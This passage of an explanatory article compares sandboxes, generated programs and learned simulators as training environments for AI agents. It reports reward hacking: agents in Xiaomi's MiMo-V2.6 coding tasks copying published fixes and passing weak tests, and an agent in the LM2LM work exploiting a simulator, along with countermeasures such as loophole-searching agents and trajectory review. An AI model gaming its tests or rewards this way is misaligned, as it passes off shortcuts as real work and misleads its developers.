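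Using real programs written by people doesn't prevent exploitation either, because the reward can be wrong even when every transition is exact. In Xiaomi's coding tasks, the agent repairs a real project and automated tests determine whether it succeeded. *MiMo-V2.6* describes tests that did not check required behaviour or rejected valid solutions. It also describes agents that copied an already published fix instead of working out the repair. Training would have reinforced this shortcut because the tests passed.

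Xiaomi's countermeasures took considerable effort:

- Before training, an agent attempted each coding task four times, and a second agent compared the test results with its own assessment of every solution.
- The developers removed traces of the solution from the environments and restricted network access.
- Another agent searched for remaining loopholes. It found many that the developers had not seen in training, and they repeated the cleaning and searching until it found no more.
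- During training, reviewers regularly checked the agent's trajectories, and confirmed cases of cheating earned no reward.

The last measure was necessary because a policy that keeps changing may find shortcuts that no earlier search uncovered.

### Which choice suits which software

For terminals, code repositories, databases and applications that a developer can install, the evidence favours sandboxes. They cost a small fraction of what a large simulator costs for short steps, and inspecting the final state gives a better reward than reading a trajectory. A simulator can still save time if the real output always replaces its predictions, as in ObsSpec.

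Business software with known rules, such as a shop's returns system, is nearly as clear a case. If a developer can describe the rules well enough for a language model to simulate them, a language model can usually also turn them into code, though someone has to check that the code enforces them. *Agent World Model* found that generated programs trained better agents than a prompted simulator, and EnvSimBench found that even frontier models given the code mispredicted most state changes.

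Live websites and search engines are different because their content is too large to copy and changes constantly. A simulator trained on real pages can provide varied practice there, as *WebWorld* did, but accuracy remains poor. The best model scored 37.8 out of 100 on *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s test of simulated search. The invented worlds avoid this weakness because they have no real facts to get wrong, so the simulator only has to stay consistent with its own database. They suit general skills such as searching and comparing sources, but they can't teach an agent how a particular site behaves.

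For proprietary systems and irreversible actions, such as bank transfers, a developer has to choose between two approximations, a generated program or a language-model simulator, neither of which contains the bank's hidden rules. None of these studies compared the two on such a system. A program seems the safer starting point because its mistakes are repeatable and can be inspected, and a simulator can be added for situations that nobody has programmed. Either way, the agent needs a final test in the owner's test system.

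Learned simulators have the clearest advantage when experiments are slow. If a training run takes 45 hours on a graphics processor, a sandbox isolates the run but doesn't shorten it, while a simulator's prediction takes almost no time by comparison. The LM2LM results show this benefit, but also that it depends on correction from real runs, since the agent learned to exploit the simulator when it trained without them.
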